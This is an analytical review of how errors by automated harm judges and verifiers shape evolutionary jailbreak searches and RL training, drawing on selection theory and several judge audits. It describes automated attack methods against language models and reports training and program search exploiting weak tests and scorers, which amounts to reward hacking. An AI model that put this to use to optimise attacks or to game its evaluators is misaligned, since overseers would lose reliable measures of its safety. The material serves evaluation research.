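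With single yes/no verdicts, heritability is much lower. In a population where half the prompts have p = 0.10 and half have p = 0.20, the judge with J = 0.70 flags 25.5% of prompts. Among parents chosen by tournaments of two, 44.5% are flagged, so selection appears to have gained 19 percentage points. But heritability is only 0.0064, so the expected flag rate of the offspring rises by about 0.12 points. The breeder's equation and the tournament calculation both predict that the share of prompts with p = 0.20 will rise from 50% to 51.75%. Even a perfect judge would raise heritability only to 0.02.

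The same reasoning gives the classic result on noise. Selection intensity is the selection differential divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For a fixed rule such as a tournament of two, noise doesn't change this ratio when the calculation uses the noisy scores. Measured against true quality, however, selection intensity falls by a factor of

√(1 + noise variance / true variance)

In the graded example, the factor is √5, or about 2.2. Miller and Goldberg modeled this loss in their 1995 paper *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*. Their model accurately predicted how fast a genetic algorithm converged on a bit-counting problem, over a wide range of tournament sizes and noise levels.

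Sastry, Pelikan and Goldberg (2004), in *Efficiency Enhancement of Genetic Algorithms via Building-Block-Wise Fitness Estimation*, use an approximate version in which convergence time grows by the same factor. They replaced some candidates' scores with estimates that took less computation and treated the estimation error as noise. Simulations on two test problems roughly matched the predicted slowdown, but the predictions began to fail once about three quarters of the offspring received estimated scores.

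### The selection scheme also matters

In fitness-proportionate selection, each candidate's expected number of offspring is proportional to its score. According to Liu and colleagues, Miller and Goldberg proved that bell-shaped noise with an average of zero does not reduce selection pressure under this scheme. The noise raises some scores and lowers others, so a candidate's expected score stays the same.

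False positives raise every prompt's expected score, which shrinks the ratio between prompts' scores. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives a medical example in which two groups have event rates of 10% and 5%. If a study detects 90% of events and wrongly records an event for 5% of people without one, the true ratio of 2 appears as 1.46. Cappelleri and Chambers show that a test with no false positives preserves the ratio however many cases it misses, because it lowers both rates by the same factor.

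In a finite population, proportionate selection loses most of its advantage with a judge that misses many harmful responses but rarely raises a false alarm. With yes/no scores, only flagged prompts reproduce, so missed successes reduce the number of parents.

A rare prompt with p = 0.20 among 30 prompts with p = 0.10, again with J = 0.70, has an advantage s of 0.29/0.22 − 1 = 0.32 under proportionate selection, compared with 0.07 in a tournament. But under proportionate selection only the flagged 22% of the population reproduces, which lowers the effective population size, Ne, to about 6.6. In tournaments, unflagged prompts also leave some offspring, and Ne is about 26. The product Ne·s is therefore similar, at 2.1 for proportionate selection and 1.8 for tournaments. For proportionate selection with yes/no scores, this product always equals N·J·Δp, so a lower J weakens selection relative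 to drift even when false negatives cause the entire reduction.

Rattray and Shapiro, in *Noisy Fitness Evaluation in Genetic Algorithms and the Dynamics of Learning*, criticise Miller and Goldberg's analysis for treating the population as infinite. They studied Boltzmann selection, which gives a candidate with score F a weight of e^(βF), where β sets the strength of selection. In an infinite population, bell-shaped noise multiplies the expected weight of every candidate by the same factor and has no effect. In a finite one, a few lucky candidates get very large weights, so the population loses variation faster and improves less. For weak selection, they found that a larger population can cancel the effect:

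N = N₀·e^((βσ)²)

N₀ is the population size without noise, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. When βσ = 0.5, the population has to be 28% larger than N₀.

With graded scores, the selection scheme can determine which candidate wins. Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011), in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, analysed infinite populations whose candidates have different spreads of scores. Proportionate selection favours the candidate with the highest average score. Truncation selection, which breeds only from a fixed top fraction, favours the candidate with the highest score at the matching percentile, and tournaments may never settle on one winner. Single yes/no scores avoid this disagreement because the flag rate fully determines a prompt's distribution of scores.

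### Learning, neutral drift and anti-learning

Training a language model with automated feedback raises a similar problem. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers a question several times, a program called a verifier marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the answers marked right more likely. Verifiers make mistakes too, especially when checking code, where a wrong program may pass a weak set of tests.

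Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled this process in January 2026. They group a model's possible answers into recurring types and treat training as natural selection among them. Under GRPO, a widely used training method that compares each answer with others to the same question, the share q of wrong answers changes at a rate proportional to

−(J/σ)·q²(1 − q)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of J alone sets the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out and the model learns. If J is 0, only neutral drift remains. If J is below 0, wrong answers take over, which Rad and colleagues call anti-learning. In their model, errors that leave J positive slow learning without changing its end point.

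To test this, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verifier's verdicts at random. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The results after 1,410 training steps are averages over five runs:

| J | FPR | Share of correct answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
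| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The order fits the prediction, with a collapse at J = −0.1. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training catches up with clean training. The two rows with J = 0.3 also show that the kind of error can matter. GRPO divides by σ, which is larger when a verifier accepts many wrong answers. At the model's starting accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 with no false positives and 0.7 with an FPR of 0.70, consistent with the faster progress in the first case. A yes/no tournament doesn't divide by σ, so its s depends only on J.

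Random flips are a convenient kind of error because they reward the same wrong answer only some of the time, whereas real tests usually accept the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) studied such repeated errors in a preregistered experiment, meaning that the main hypotheses and analyses were fixed before the data existed. One group of runs used the three or so original tests for each of 250 programming tasks, and the other used about a hundred extra tests per task. The groups were otherwise the same, each with five runs of 400 steps.

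For the main model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on separate tasks, the runs with stronger tests finished 0.20 points ahead (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), which was within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Throughout training, about 15% of rewarded answers failed the stronger tests. A manual audit confirmed that about half of these were wrong, while the rest failed because of problems such as faults in the extra tests.

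Zhang compares these results with the theory of Rad and colleagues in the discussion, so the comparison itself was not a preregistered test. Weak tests still separate right from wrong programs on average, so J is above 0 and the theory predicts that wrong answers will die out rather than multiply. Their share didn't grow in any of three model families, but it fell in only one and stayed flat in the other two. New runs of 800 steps in two of the families also showed no growth, although the test in one of them would probably have missed a rise of four points.

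The formula s = JΔp suggests one reason why wrong answers persisted. A test suite's average J may be well above 0 even if its feedback is neutral or misleading in some cases. If the suite accepts a particular wrong program every time, that program earns the same reward as a correct one, so there is no selection between them. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted answer, every accepted answer was wrong according to the stronger tests, so training in those groups favoured only wrong programs.

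### What a finite population adds

The sign of J gives the expected direction of change, but a single run can go the other way. Rad and colleagues note that training has its own form of genetic drift, because each update uses a small sample of answers (eight in their experiments). The random part of an update shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

For prompts, the fixation formula shows how often chance wins. Suppose half of a population has p = 0.10 and half has p = 0.20, offspring inherit p exactly, and tournaments of two choose parents after one verdict on each prompt. The better half eventually takes over with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Ne·s)). If the judge makes both kinds of error equally often, this gives:

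| J | s | Better half takes over, N = 30 | Better half takes over, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 62% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 53% | 77% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.2 | −0.02 | 38% | 0.8% |

In the smaller population, a judge with J = 0.2 favors the better prompts, but the worse prompts still win more than one run in three. In the larger population, the better half wins reliably at J = 0.2 but almost never at J = −0.2, because a larger population also strengthens the effect of a misleading judge.

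Rudolph's *On Risky Methods for Local Selection under Noise* derives a similar formula for a population arranged in a row, where each member competes with a randomly chosen neighbour. If the better type starts in one half of the row and wins 53.5% of contests, the formula gives it an 89% chance of taking over a population of 30. This is close to the 85% in the table, although the competition is set up differently in the two calculations.

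In these examples, one type of prompt starts out twice as likely to succeed as the other. Differences may become much smaller as a run progresses. If two types differ by only 2 percentage points, Ne·s is about 0.5 in a population of 30 with a perfect judge and one response per prompt. With J = 0.7 it is about 0.35, and the better type, starting as half the population, would take over in only about 59% of runs.

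## How accurate judges are, and which errors are inherited

By the formula s = JΔp, a better prompt keeps 90% of its advantage under a judge with J = 0.9, but only 10% under a judge with J = 0.1. Two audits from 2026 compared automated judges with human labels, and at first sight their results fall at opposite ends of this range. Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 is close to perfect in one audit, while a group of four judges that includes Llama Guard 3 does little better than chance in the other.

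### Eight judges on the same responses

In the more favourable audit, *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) attacked two older Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public collection. They used GCG, an automated method that optimises a string of characters added to each request. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses without seeing any judge's verdict and counted 48 successes (4.6%).

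Wan and colleagues then ran eight judges on the same responses. One looks for stock refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success. Three are classifiers, and four are different instructions to GPT-4o, two of which state criteria for harm. The paper lists each judge's misses and false alarms, and J follows from them. Llama Guard 3, for example, missed 3 of the 48 successes and flagged 20 of the other 992 responses, so its TPR is 93.8%, its FPR is 2.0% and its J is 0.92. (The values of J here and below are calculations from published counts or rates, not figures from the papers.)

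| Judge | Missed successes (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.92 |
| Refusal matching | 7 | 27 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, graded, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o, graded, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.56 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 0.23 |

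A list of phrases beats two trained classifiers here because most failed attacks ended in a plain refusal, which is easy to recognise. The TPR estimates are imprecise because there were only 48 successes. The 95% interval runs from 83% to 98% for Llama Guard 3 and from 42% to 69% for the HarmBench classifier.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. Under the labelling guideline, any steps towards a severe goal, such as building a weapon, counted as harmful even if they would not work. For lesser requests, such as fake news, the text had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count. The judges follow different rules, which their users often adopt without comment. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. The study also had only one annotator, and another might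 have drawn the line elsewhere.

All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses, all eight accepted 10, and they disagreed on the other 112. One of the GPT-4o judges scores from 0 to 10, but its scores cluster at the two ends, so the ASR stays between 5.6% and 6.2% wherever the cutoff lies. In an evolutionary search, such a judge would work much like a yes/no judge, because its scores would give little indication of which of two refused prompts came closer to succeeding. The cutoff matters more for the judge that scores from 1 to 5. Its ASR is 4.6% if scores of 3 and above count as successes, and 1.3% if only the top score does.

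### Near-chance accuracy on flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit. It uses 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, another public collection, and made them in five ways: directly, with GCG, with a version of GCG that uses a judge's feedback, with an attacker model that rewrites the prompt (PAIR), and with Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request. Annotators rated each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers checked 90 assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

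Four judges, Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge, were tested on 2,746 of these responses, sampled so that each combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. On balanced data like this, a coin toss is right 50% of the time and J is twice the accuracy minus 1. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption, which gives a J of 0.14 or 0.06. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for one model (J = −0.10) and 58% accurate for another (J = 0.16).

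A different cutoff would not have made the judges reliable. For responses from Llama-3.1-8B, Schwinn and colleagues calculated how often JailJudge scores a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one. The result ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack, where 50% is chance. Averaging the scores of several judges did not produce a clear relation to the human ratings either. On some requests, nearly all the judges agreed but were usually wrong.

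Averaging works when judges make different mistakes, but these judges often made the same ones. Schwinn and colleagues found that on responses three judges all got wrong, the fourth judge's accuracy fell to as little as 17%. If the judges had erred independently, it would have stayed closer to its usual level of about half.

Annotators labelled only responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because labelling the rest would have used up most of the budget on obvious refusals. All these accuracies therefore describe how well the other four judges sort flagged responses, not their error rates over everything the models produced.

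The paper lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the total of 6,642. The percentages appear to be swapped, since the paper also notes that there are fewer responses at higher harm ratings. If so, only about one in five responses that StrongREJECT flagged was harmful.

Schwinn and colleagues also followed several attacks from their early steps to their late ones. The human-rated harmfulness of the responses stayed largely flat, and the judges' scores did not rise consistently. The researchers suggest that the attacks mainly break down refusals and do little to make the resulting answers more harmful. They acknowledge in their appendix that the filter limits this result too, because it removed most refusals from the early steps. Suppose a judge flags 5% of responses early in an attack and 50% later, and 22% of the flagged ones are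 harmful each time. The rate of harm among flagged responses stays the same, but the share of all responses that are flagged and harmful rises from 1.1% to 11%.

### Why the two audits disagree

Most of the contrast comes from which responses the judges had to sort. The labels of Wan and colleagues cover every response, including hundreds of refusals that any judge can recognise. Removing the 918 responses that all eight judges rejected roughly imitates the StrongREJECT filter. J then falls from 0.92 to about 0.67 for Llama Guard 3, from 0.83 to 0.49 for refusal matching, and from 0.56 to 0.48 for the HarmBench classifier. For OpenAI Moderation it falls from 0.23 to −0.34. (This assumes that none of the 918 was a labelled success. At most three were, which would raise these values by less than 0.08.)

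The filter doesn't explain everything, since 0.67 is still far from chance. The audits also used different models, attacks and definitions of harm. Schwinn and colleagues counted partial compliance as harmful even when it came with heavy caveats, so many borderline responses were labeled harmful.

The low share of harmful responses among those StrongREJECT flagged is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because even a small FPR produces more false positives than true positives when real successes are rare. If 0.6% of all responses were harmful, a judge with Llama Guard 3's error rates from the first audit would also be right about only 22% of its flags. A success rate that low is plausible for an attack that makes thousands of attempts.

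Other checks fall between the two audits. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench classifier on the data meant for validating it, 596 responses each labelled by three people. The published rates imply that 270 were harmful and that J was about 0.81. The same classifier has a J of 0.56 on the GCG responses of Wan and colleagues, and close to 0 on some of the filtered responses. Gao also gave three small general-purpose models a short set of grading instructions. They missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful responses, with J values of 0.52, 0.16 and 0.05, although better instructions might have helped.

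A judge's instructions can greatly affect its accuracy. *AutoRISE*, an automated red-teaming system, first used StrongREJECT's grading rules with its own judges, which flagged responses that merely engaged with a harmful topic. *AutoRISE* (2026) reports that new rules, based on whether the response would materially enable harm, raised the share of correct flags from 66.5% to 91.3% on 1,100 human-labelled examples.

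Llama Guard 3 did well again in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), where it agreed with two human raters on 92 of 97 responses, and all five errors were false alarms. Human raters also disagree with each other, which limits how high any measured J can be. When four of the Rainbow Teaming researchers labelled 100 responses from their archives, they agreed with each other 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% and with the original Llama Guard 78%.

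A judge therefore has no single J, and its J may fall during a run. At the start, most comparisons are between a refusal and something else, and most judges handle those well. As selection removes the prompts that draw plain refusals, a growing share of the remaining harmless responses are hard for the judge to tell from harmful ones. A J measured on the first generation could be too high for the thirtieth.

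### Errors that differ between targets and topics

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) do not support the conclusions drawn from them. In one of its examples, from a 2024 study, the choice of judge reversed which of two Claude models looked safer. A rule-based judge put the ASR at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

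They also show how this can happen when a judge is equally accurate on both models. In their example, each model gives a harmful response half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the expected ASR is 60% for one and 46% for the other. These numbers imply a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second, so J is 0.60 for both. A fair comparison therefore requires equal false positive rates as well as equal J.

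Wan and colleagues found a similar reversal and traced it to particular topics. By human label, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% to Llama-3, which is no clear difference. OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look more than twice as vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5%. It had flagged 34 harmless Llama-3 responses, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The moderation model reads the response without the request, and a refusal that mentions a bomb can look dangerous to it. The HarmBench classifier leaned the other way, with 1.9% for Llama-3 and 4.4% for Llama-2, because it missed 14 successful requests for misinformation. (That gap is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.)

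Shelar and Desell's search could have the same weakness. It uses an OpenAI moderation model's rating for illicit content, not the overall flag, so the J of 0.23 doesn't directly apply. But its penalty for refusals is small, so a refusal with a mistakenly high rating would stay near the top of the population.

Newer judges still make uneven errors. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a panel of three automated evaluators with 600 human labels of responses from models including Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The panel agreed with the human labels on 89% of the examples, and its false positive rate was below 5% for every model. But it missed 33% of the true successes in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity. The rates for all responses could differ, because much of the sample was deliberately split evenly between flagged and unflagged responses.

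Differences like these would affect an evolutionary search. Suppose a biology prompt and a cybersecurity prompt both have p = 0.20, and the judge's FPR is 3% on both topics. With the miss rates above, the judge flags the biology prompt's responses 15.8% of the time and the cybersecurity prompt's 20.1% of the time. In tournaments of two, the cybersecurity prompt has an advantage of s = 0.043 although the prompts are equally good. The biology prompt would need a p of about 0.27 to be flagged as often. The biology prompt's offspring would face the same disadvantage, because a rewritten prompt usually keeps its parent's topic.

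### Three kinds of judge error

A judge's error rate measures how often it is wrong but not whether it repeats the same mistakes, which matters just as much for a search that breeds prompts. Errors can change each time the judge scores a response, stay the same for that response, or recur in the prompt's descendants.

| Error | Scoring the same response again | Scoring fresh responses to the same prompt | Scoring offspring |
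|---|---|---|---|
| Re-rolled at each scoring | Averages out | Averages out | Not inherited |
| Fixed for a given response | Remains | Averages out | Not inherited |
| Inherited along a lineage | Remains | Remains | Inherited |

Re-rolled errors arise because many judges, like the target, choose their words at random. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had language models judge the same material three times. On one general test of answer quality, the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Safety judges may be more consistent. When *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) scored identical outputs three times for safety, each model's average hardly changed, but individual verdicts could still have flipped in both directions and cancelled out.

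Repeated scoring works well against errors that vary randomly between scorings. If a judge has an independent 20% chance of flagging a harmless response each time, a majority vote over five scorings lowers its false positive rate to about 6%. If a judge instead always flags the same fifth of harmless responses, its rate stays at 20% after five votes. An ordinary audit can't distinguish these judges because it scores each response once and would measure the same false positive rate for both.

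A judge can repeat a wrong score. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which scored every response three times with two small local models, reported self-consistency separately from agreement with people. These repeated errors often depend on details of wording. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), safety judges changed their verdicts when the same response was paraphrased or translated. New responses to a prompt usually differ in wording, so such an error may appear on one and not on the next.

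But a prompt also influences how the target writes. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that small changes to a response that leave it just as harmful can raise a judge's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points. If a prompt reliably elicits a style that the judge misreads, the judge will repeat its mistake on fresh responses. If rewriting the prompt also preserves whatever produces that style, the judge will misjudge responses to the offspring too, so the error is inherited. Inheritance is a matter of degree because rewriting may usually preserve that feature but occasionally lose it.

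### How repeated sampling collects false positives

A search that makes many attempts will find some of its judge's mistakes even if it never uses them to generate new attempts. The clearest case is Best-of-N, which tries many independent variations and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the responses. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, 10,000 attempts against a model that refuses every time would produce about ten false alarms, and the attack would almost certainly count as a success.

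Schwinn and colleagues found this pattern in their labels. For Best-of-N, a single flagged response was weak evidence that the model had done anything harmful. In their main example, Best-of-N initially had the highest ASR of all the attacks. After they multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flags that were correct, Best-of-N had the lowest.

One recommendation is to collect several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one flagged response is truly harmful is 22% with one flag, 71% with five and 92% with ten. The independence assumption is weak, because a judge can flag all ten responses for the same wrong reason, in which case the extra responses don't help.

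In evolutionary search, a falsely flagged prompt can also become a parent. If the judge's error was random, the offspring are no more likely than other prompts to be falsely flagged. If a feature of the prompt caused the error, offspring that inherit the feature tend to be falsely flagged too, so false positives of this kind multiply over generations.

### Misdirected selection

Selection can act on a judge error that is inherited. Scores then rise from generation to generation while true success does not, and the population may fill with prompts that fool the judge. This is misdirected selection rather than drift, because the scores consistently steer the search towards the wrong goal.

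The tournament calculation shows how strong it can be. For two prompts with the same p,

s = p·ΔTPR + (1 − p)·ΔFPR

where ΔTPR and ΔFPR are the differences in the judge's error rates between them. When p is small, nearly all of the effect comes from false positives. Take two prompts with p = 0.05, one of which has a feature that raises the judge's FPR from 2% to 12%. That feature is worth s = 0.095. If the judge's TPR is 90%, a real improvement from p = 0.05 to p = 0.10 is worth only 0.044, less than half as much.

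By Kimura's formula, a single prompt with that feature has about a 17% chance of taking over a population of 30, five times the chance of a neutral prompt. In a population of 300, its chance is still about 17%, but that is 52 times the neutral chance. A larger population strengthens the misleading signal relative to random drift, as it does with a judge whose J is negative.

High heritability does not prevent the search from selecting for a judge's errors. The breeder's equation predicts the change in scores, and offspring can inherit the traits that mislead a judge as reliably as they inherit real quality. If inherited errors account for twice as much of the variance in scores as true quality does, and the two are independent, two thirds of the expected gain in scores comes from judge error.

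*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about unexpected AI behaviour, includes Mikayel Samvelyan's account of developing Rainbow Teaming. The first version scored prompts by a classifier's estimate that the target's response was unsafe. The search found prompts so unlike ordinary text that they confused the classifier as well as the target. The classifier began to mark safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with ineffective prompts.

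Samvelyan and colleagues compared a version of the search that used Llama Guard's score with one that used the pairwise judge. The score-based version reached a higher ASR according to Llama Guard but a lower one according to GPT-4, and its prompts also looked worse on inspection. The researchers interpreted this as overfitting to Llama Guard. The pairwise judge did better in this test, but it could also have weaknesses that a search might exploit.

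Program search is a starker example, because it is easier to verify what a program does. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) checked five automatic scorers and found that three accepted programs that skipped most of their task. In the worst run on one scheduling problem, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score that exploit earned. In another task, the scorer calculated the bill using network costs that programs could supply themselves. Rerunning the scorer gave the same wrong answer every time.

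Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a 2024 system that filled an archive with programming puzzles and used a language model to label the skills each puzzle required. Some puzzles came with comments that listed skills the code did not use, and the model included those skills in its labels. The archive looked diverse, but most of its labels were wrong. The developers solved the problem simply by hiding the comments from the labelling model.

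A search can still improve real attack success when its judge is imperfect. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, a 2026 attack study, reported a corrected success rate that was lower than the judge's figure but still clearly above that of the method without optimisation. A judge's scores can reflect both real harm and the judge's errors, and the result of the search depends on which of the two varies more between prompts and passes more reliably to their offspring.

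One warning sign is a growing gap between the scores from the judge that guides the search and those from an independent judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this in reinforcement learning by scoring the model's responses every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount doesn't make the gap grow, so a widening gap suggests that training is exploiting something that only one of the judges rewards.

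Finding no gap between two judges is weaker evidence, because they may share the same weakness, as the judges in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues often did. *REPRO* reports an ASR of 100%, and two re-evaluations gave the same figure. A further check on archived replies from five of its 36 targets found no false positives. But the paper treats the share of false successes as unknown, because the judge under examination had steered the search, which could have collected the errors that such a check would miss. It calls for a comparison with a trusted standard that played no part in the search.

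## When the target refuses everything or nothing

An exam that every student fails doesn't show which of them knows most. Statisticians call this a floor effect. The opposite is a ceiling effect, where an exam is so easy that everyone gets full marks. In red-teaming, a target that refuses nearly every prompt produces a floor effect, and one that complies with nearly every prompt produces a ceiling effect.

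Both effects weaken selection because s = JΔp. If no prompt in the population succeeds more than 0.2% of the time, or if every prompt succeeds at least 99.8% of the time, Δp can't exceed 0.002. A better judge can't make up for this, because J is never more than 1.

### A strict target in numbers

If two prompts have p = 0.001 and p = 0.002, the second is twice as good as the first, but s is at most 0.001. Even with a perfect judge, 99.7% of tournaments between them end in a tie. By Kimura's formula, a single copy of the better prompt has a 3.43% chance of taking over a population of 30, compared with 3.33% for a neutral prompt. Raising Ne·s to 1 would require an effective population size (Ne) of 1,000. The calculations in this section are not from the literature unless a source is named.

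Success rates this low are realistic, at least for plain requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of clearly violating requests, so the average p was about 0.012. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.5* gives 99.78% for that later model, an average p of about 0.002, and calls the test saturated.

An average success rate of 0.2% could mean that every request succeeds one time in 500, or that one request in 500 succeeds every time. In the second case, the scores give the search no guidance until it happens to find the weak request. Δp is then close to 1, and selection works well.

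### When most flags are false

On a strict target, even a good judge flags mostly harmless responses. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02, the figures are:

| True success probability p | Responses flagged | Flagged responses that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.1% | 4% |
| 0.002 | 2.2% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 2.9% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 10.8% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 98% |

A run of 30 prompts over 30 generations sends 900 queries. If every prompt has p = 0.001, this judge will flag about 19 responses, and on average fewer than one of them will be harmful.

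If the judge's error rates are the same for every prompt, these false positives barely weaken tournament selection further. The selection coefficient falls from an already negligible 0.001 to 0.00088. But a tiny difference in error rates can now reverse the direction of selection. A judge with an FPR of 2.1% for the worse prompt and 2.0% for the better one flags the worse prompt slightly more often.

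Real judges differ by much more than that from one request to another. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) attacked a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with Best-of-N, using 10,000 random variations of each of 400 harmful requests. Two classifiers scored the four million responses, and Biroli labelled 500 of them by hand, leaving out 37 as unclear. Only 14% of the responses flagged by Granite Guardian were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter HarmBench classifier.

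On the 20 requests hardest to break, only 2 of 97 labelled responses flagged by Granite Guardian alone were harmful. The published counts imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses to those 20 requests and about 4% of responses to the others. That gap is more than 20 times the 0.1 points that would cancel a doubling of p in the example above. A search that bred prompts across all these requests could easily favour those whose responses Granite Guardian wrongly flags most often.

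### Two searches with flat scores

Mitra found both a floor and a ceiling in a May 2026 study. The search evolved short lists of choices, mainly one of six attack strategies and one of six ways to encode the text, and a template turned each list into a prompt. The archive had 216 cells, one for each combination of strategy, encoding and length range. Each run had a population of 30 and lasted 30 generations, or 20 generations for Devstral-small-2, a small coding model without dedicated safety training.

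The judge looks for stock refusal phrases. It gives 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous response and 1.0 for compliance, although the results also include scores of 0.8. The best scores for the six strategies were:

| Target | Strategies at 0.8 or above | Strategies at 0.4 | Strategies refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small-2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | 3 | 1 |
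| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Every strategy stopped at 0.4 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mitra writes that this uniform response "starves MAP-Elites of gradient signal", because no cell is meaningfully better than any other. In the main results, all six strategies reached 1.0 against Devstral-small-2, but an appendix lists some of the best prompts against it at 0.8.

The judge may contribute as much to the flat scores as the targets do. It gives 0.4 to every response it classifies as ambiguous, so a near miss and a polite change of subject get the same score. Mitra checked 50 responses by hand and estimated that the judge had misclassified about 12%, mostly by scoring ambiguous replies as refusals. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 24%. Mitra found no refusals scored as compliance, but the false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that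 rate, false positives would outnumber real successes on a strict target.

Every run also used the same generic request for help with something harmful but unspecified. According to the paper's ethics statement, no actual harmful outputs were generated. If so, even a score of 1.0 shows only willingness to engage with the request, and p as used here may have been zero for all four targets.

Mitra acknowledges that the budget was also small and does not claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would withstand a larger search. But 900 queries are plenty for this search space, which has only 36 combinations of strategy and encoding. Random sampling would try them all in about 150 queries on average. The differences between targets might therefore have appeared without any selection, and the study has no run with random parents for comparison.

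Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, found a similar plateau with a much larger budget. Their archive has 625 cells, and each run sends 15,000 queries to the target. Two language models judge each response in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score becomes the response's score. Against GPT-5-Mini, the search filled 72% of the cells, but no score exceeded 0.50. Three other methods, including random prompts, also peaked at exactly 0.50. Munshi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of strong alignment.

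The limit may instead come from the scale. Each judge gives a safe-or-unsafe vote and a confidence score, and an appendix lists a weight of 0.5 for combining votes with probabilities. If half the score depends on the vote, a response that both judges consider safe can't score above 0.50. The paper doesn't give this explanation, which is inferred from the listed settings. One method also stopped at exactly 0.50 against a different target, GPT-OSS-20B, which fits this explanation better than one specific to GPT-5-Mini. The judges may still be right that no response was harmful, but if the scale sets the limit, differences below 0.50 would be a poor measure of how close a prompt came to succeeding.

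Llama-3-8B was near the ceiling in the same study, with an average score of 0.93. Random prompts filled 33 cells, 30 of which (91%) scored above 0.5. The evolved archive filled 394 cells, 94% of which scored above 0.5. Evolution therefore found many more kinds of successful prompt, but its prompts were hardly more likely to score well than random ones.

### Coarse scales and bunched scores

A coarse scale can give different prompts the same score. *EvoFlint* (2026), which evolves attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, argues against using yes/no success as the main score. A strategy that draws partial compliance before the target refuses is more promising than one that is always refused, but a yes/no score rates them the same and "gives evolution nothing to climb". *EvoFlint* therefore also records the most severe response in any turn.

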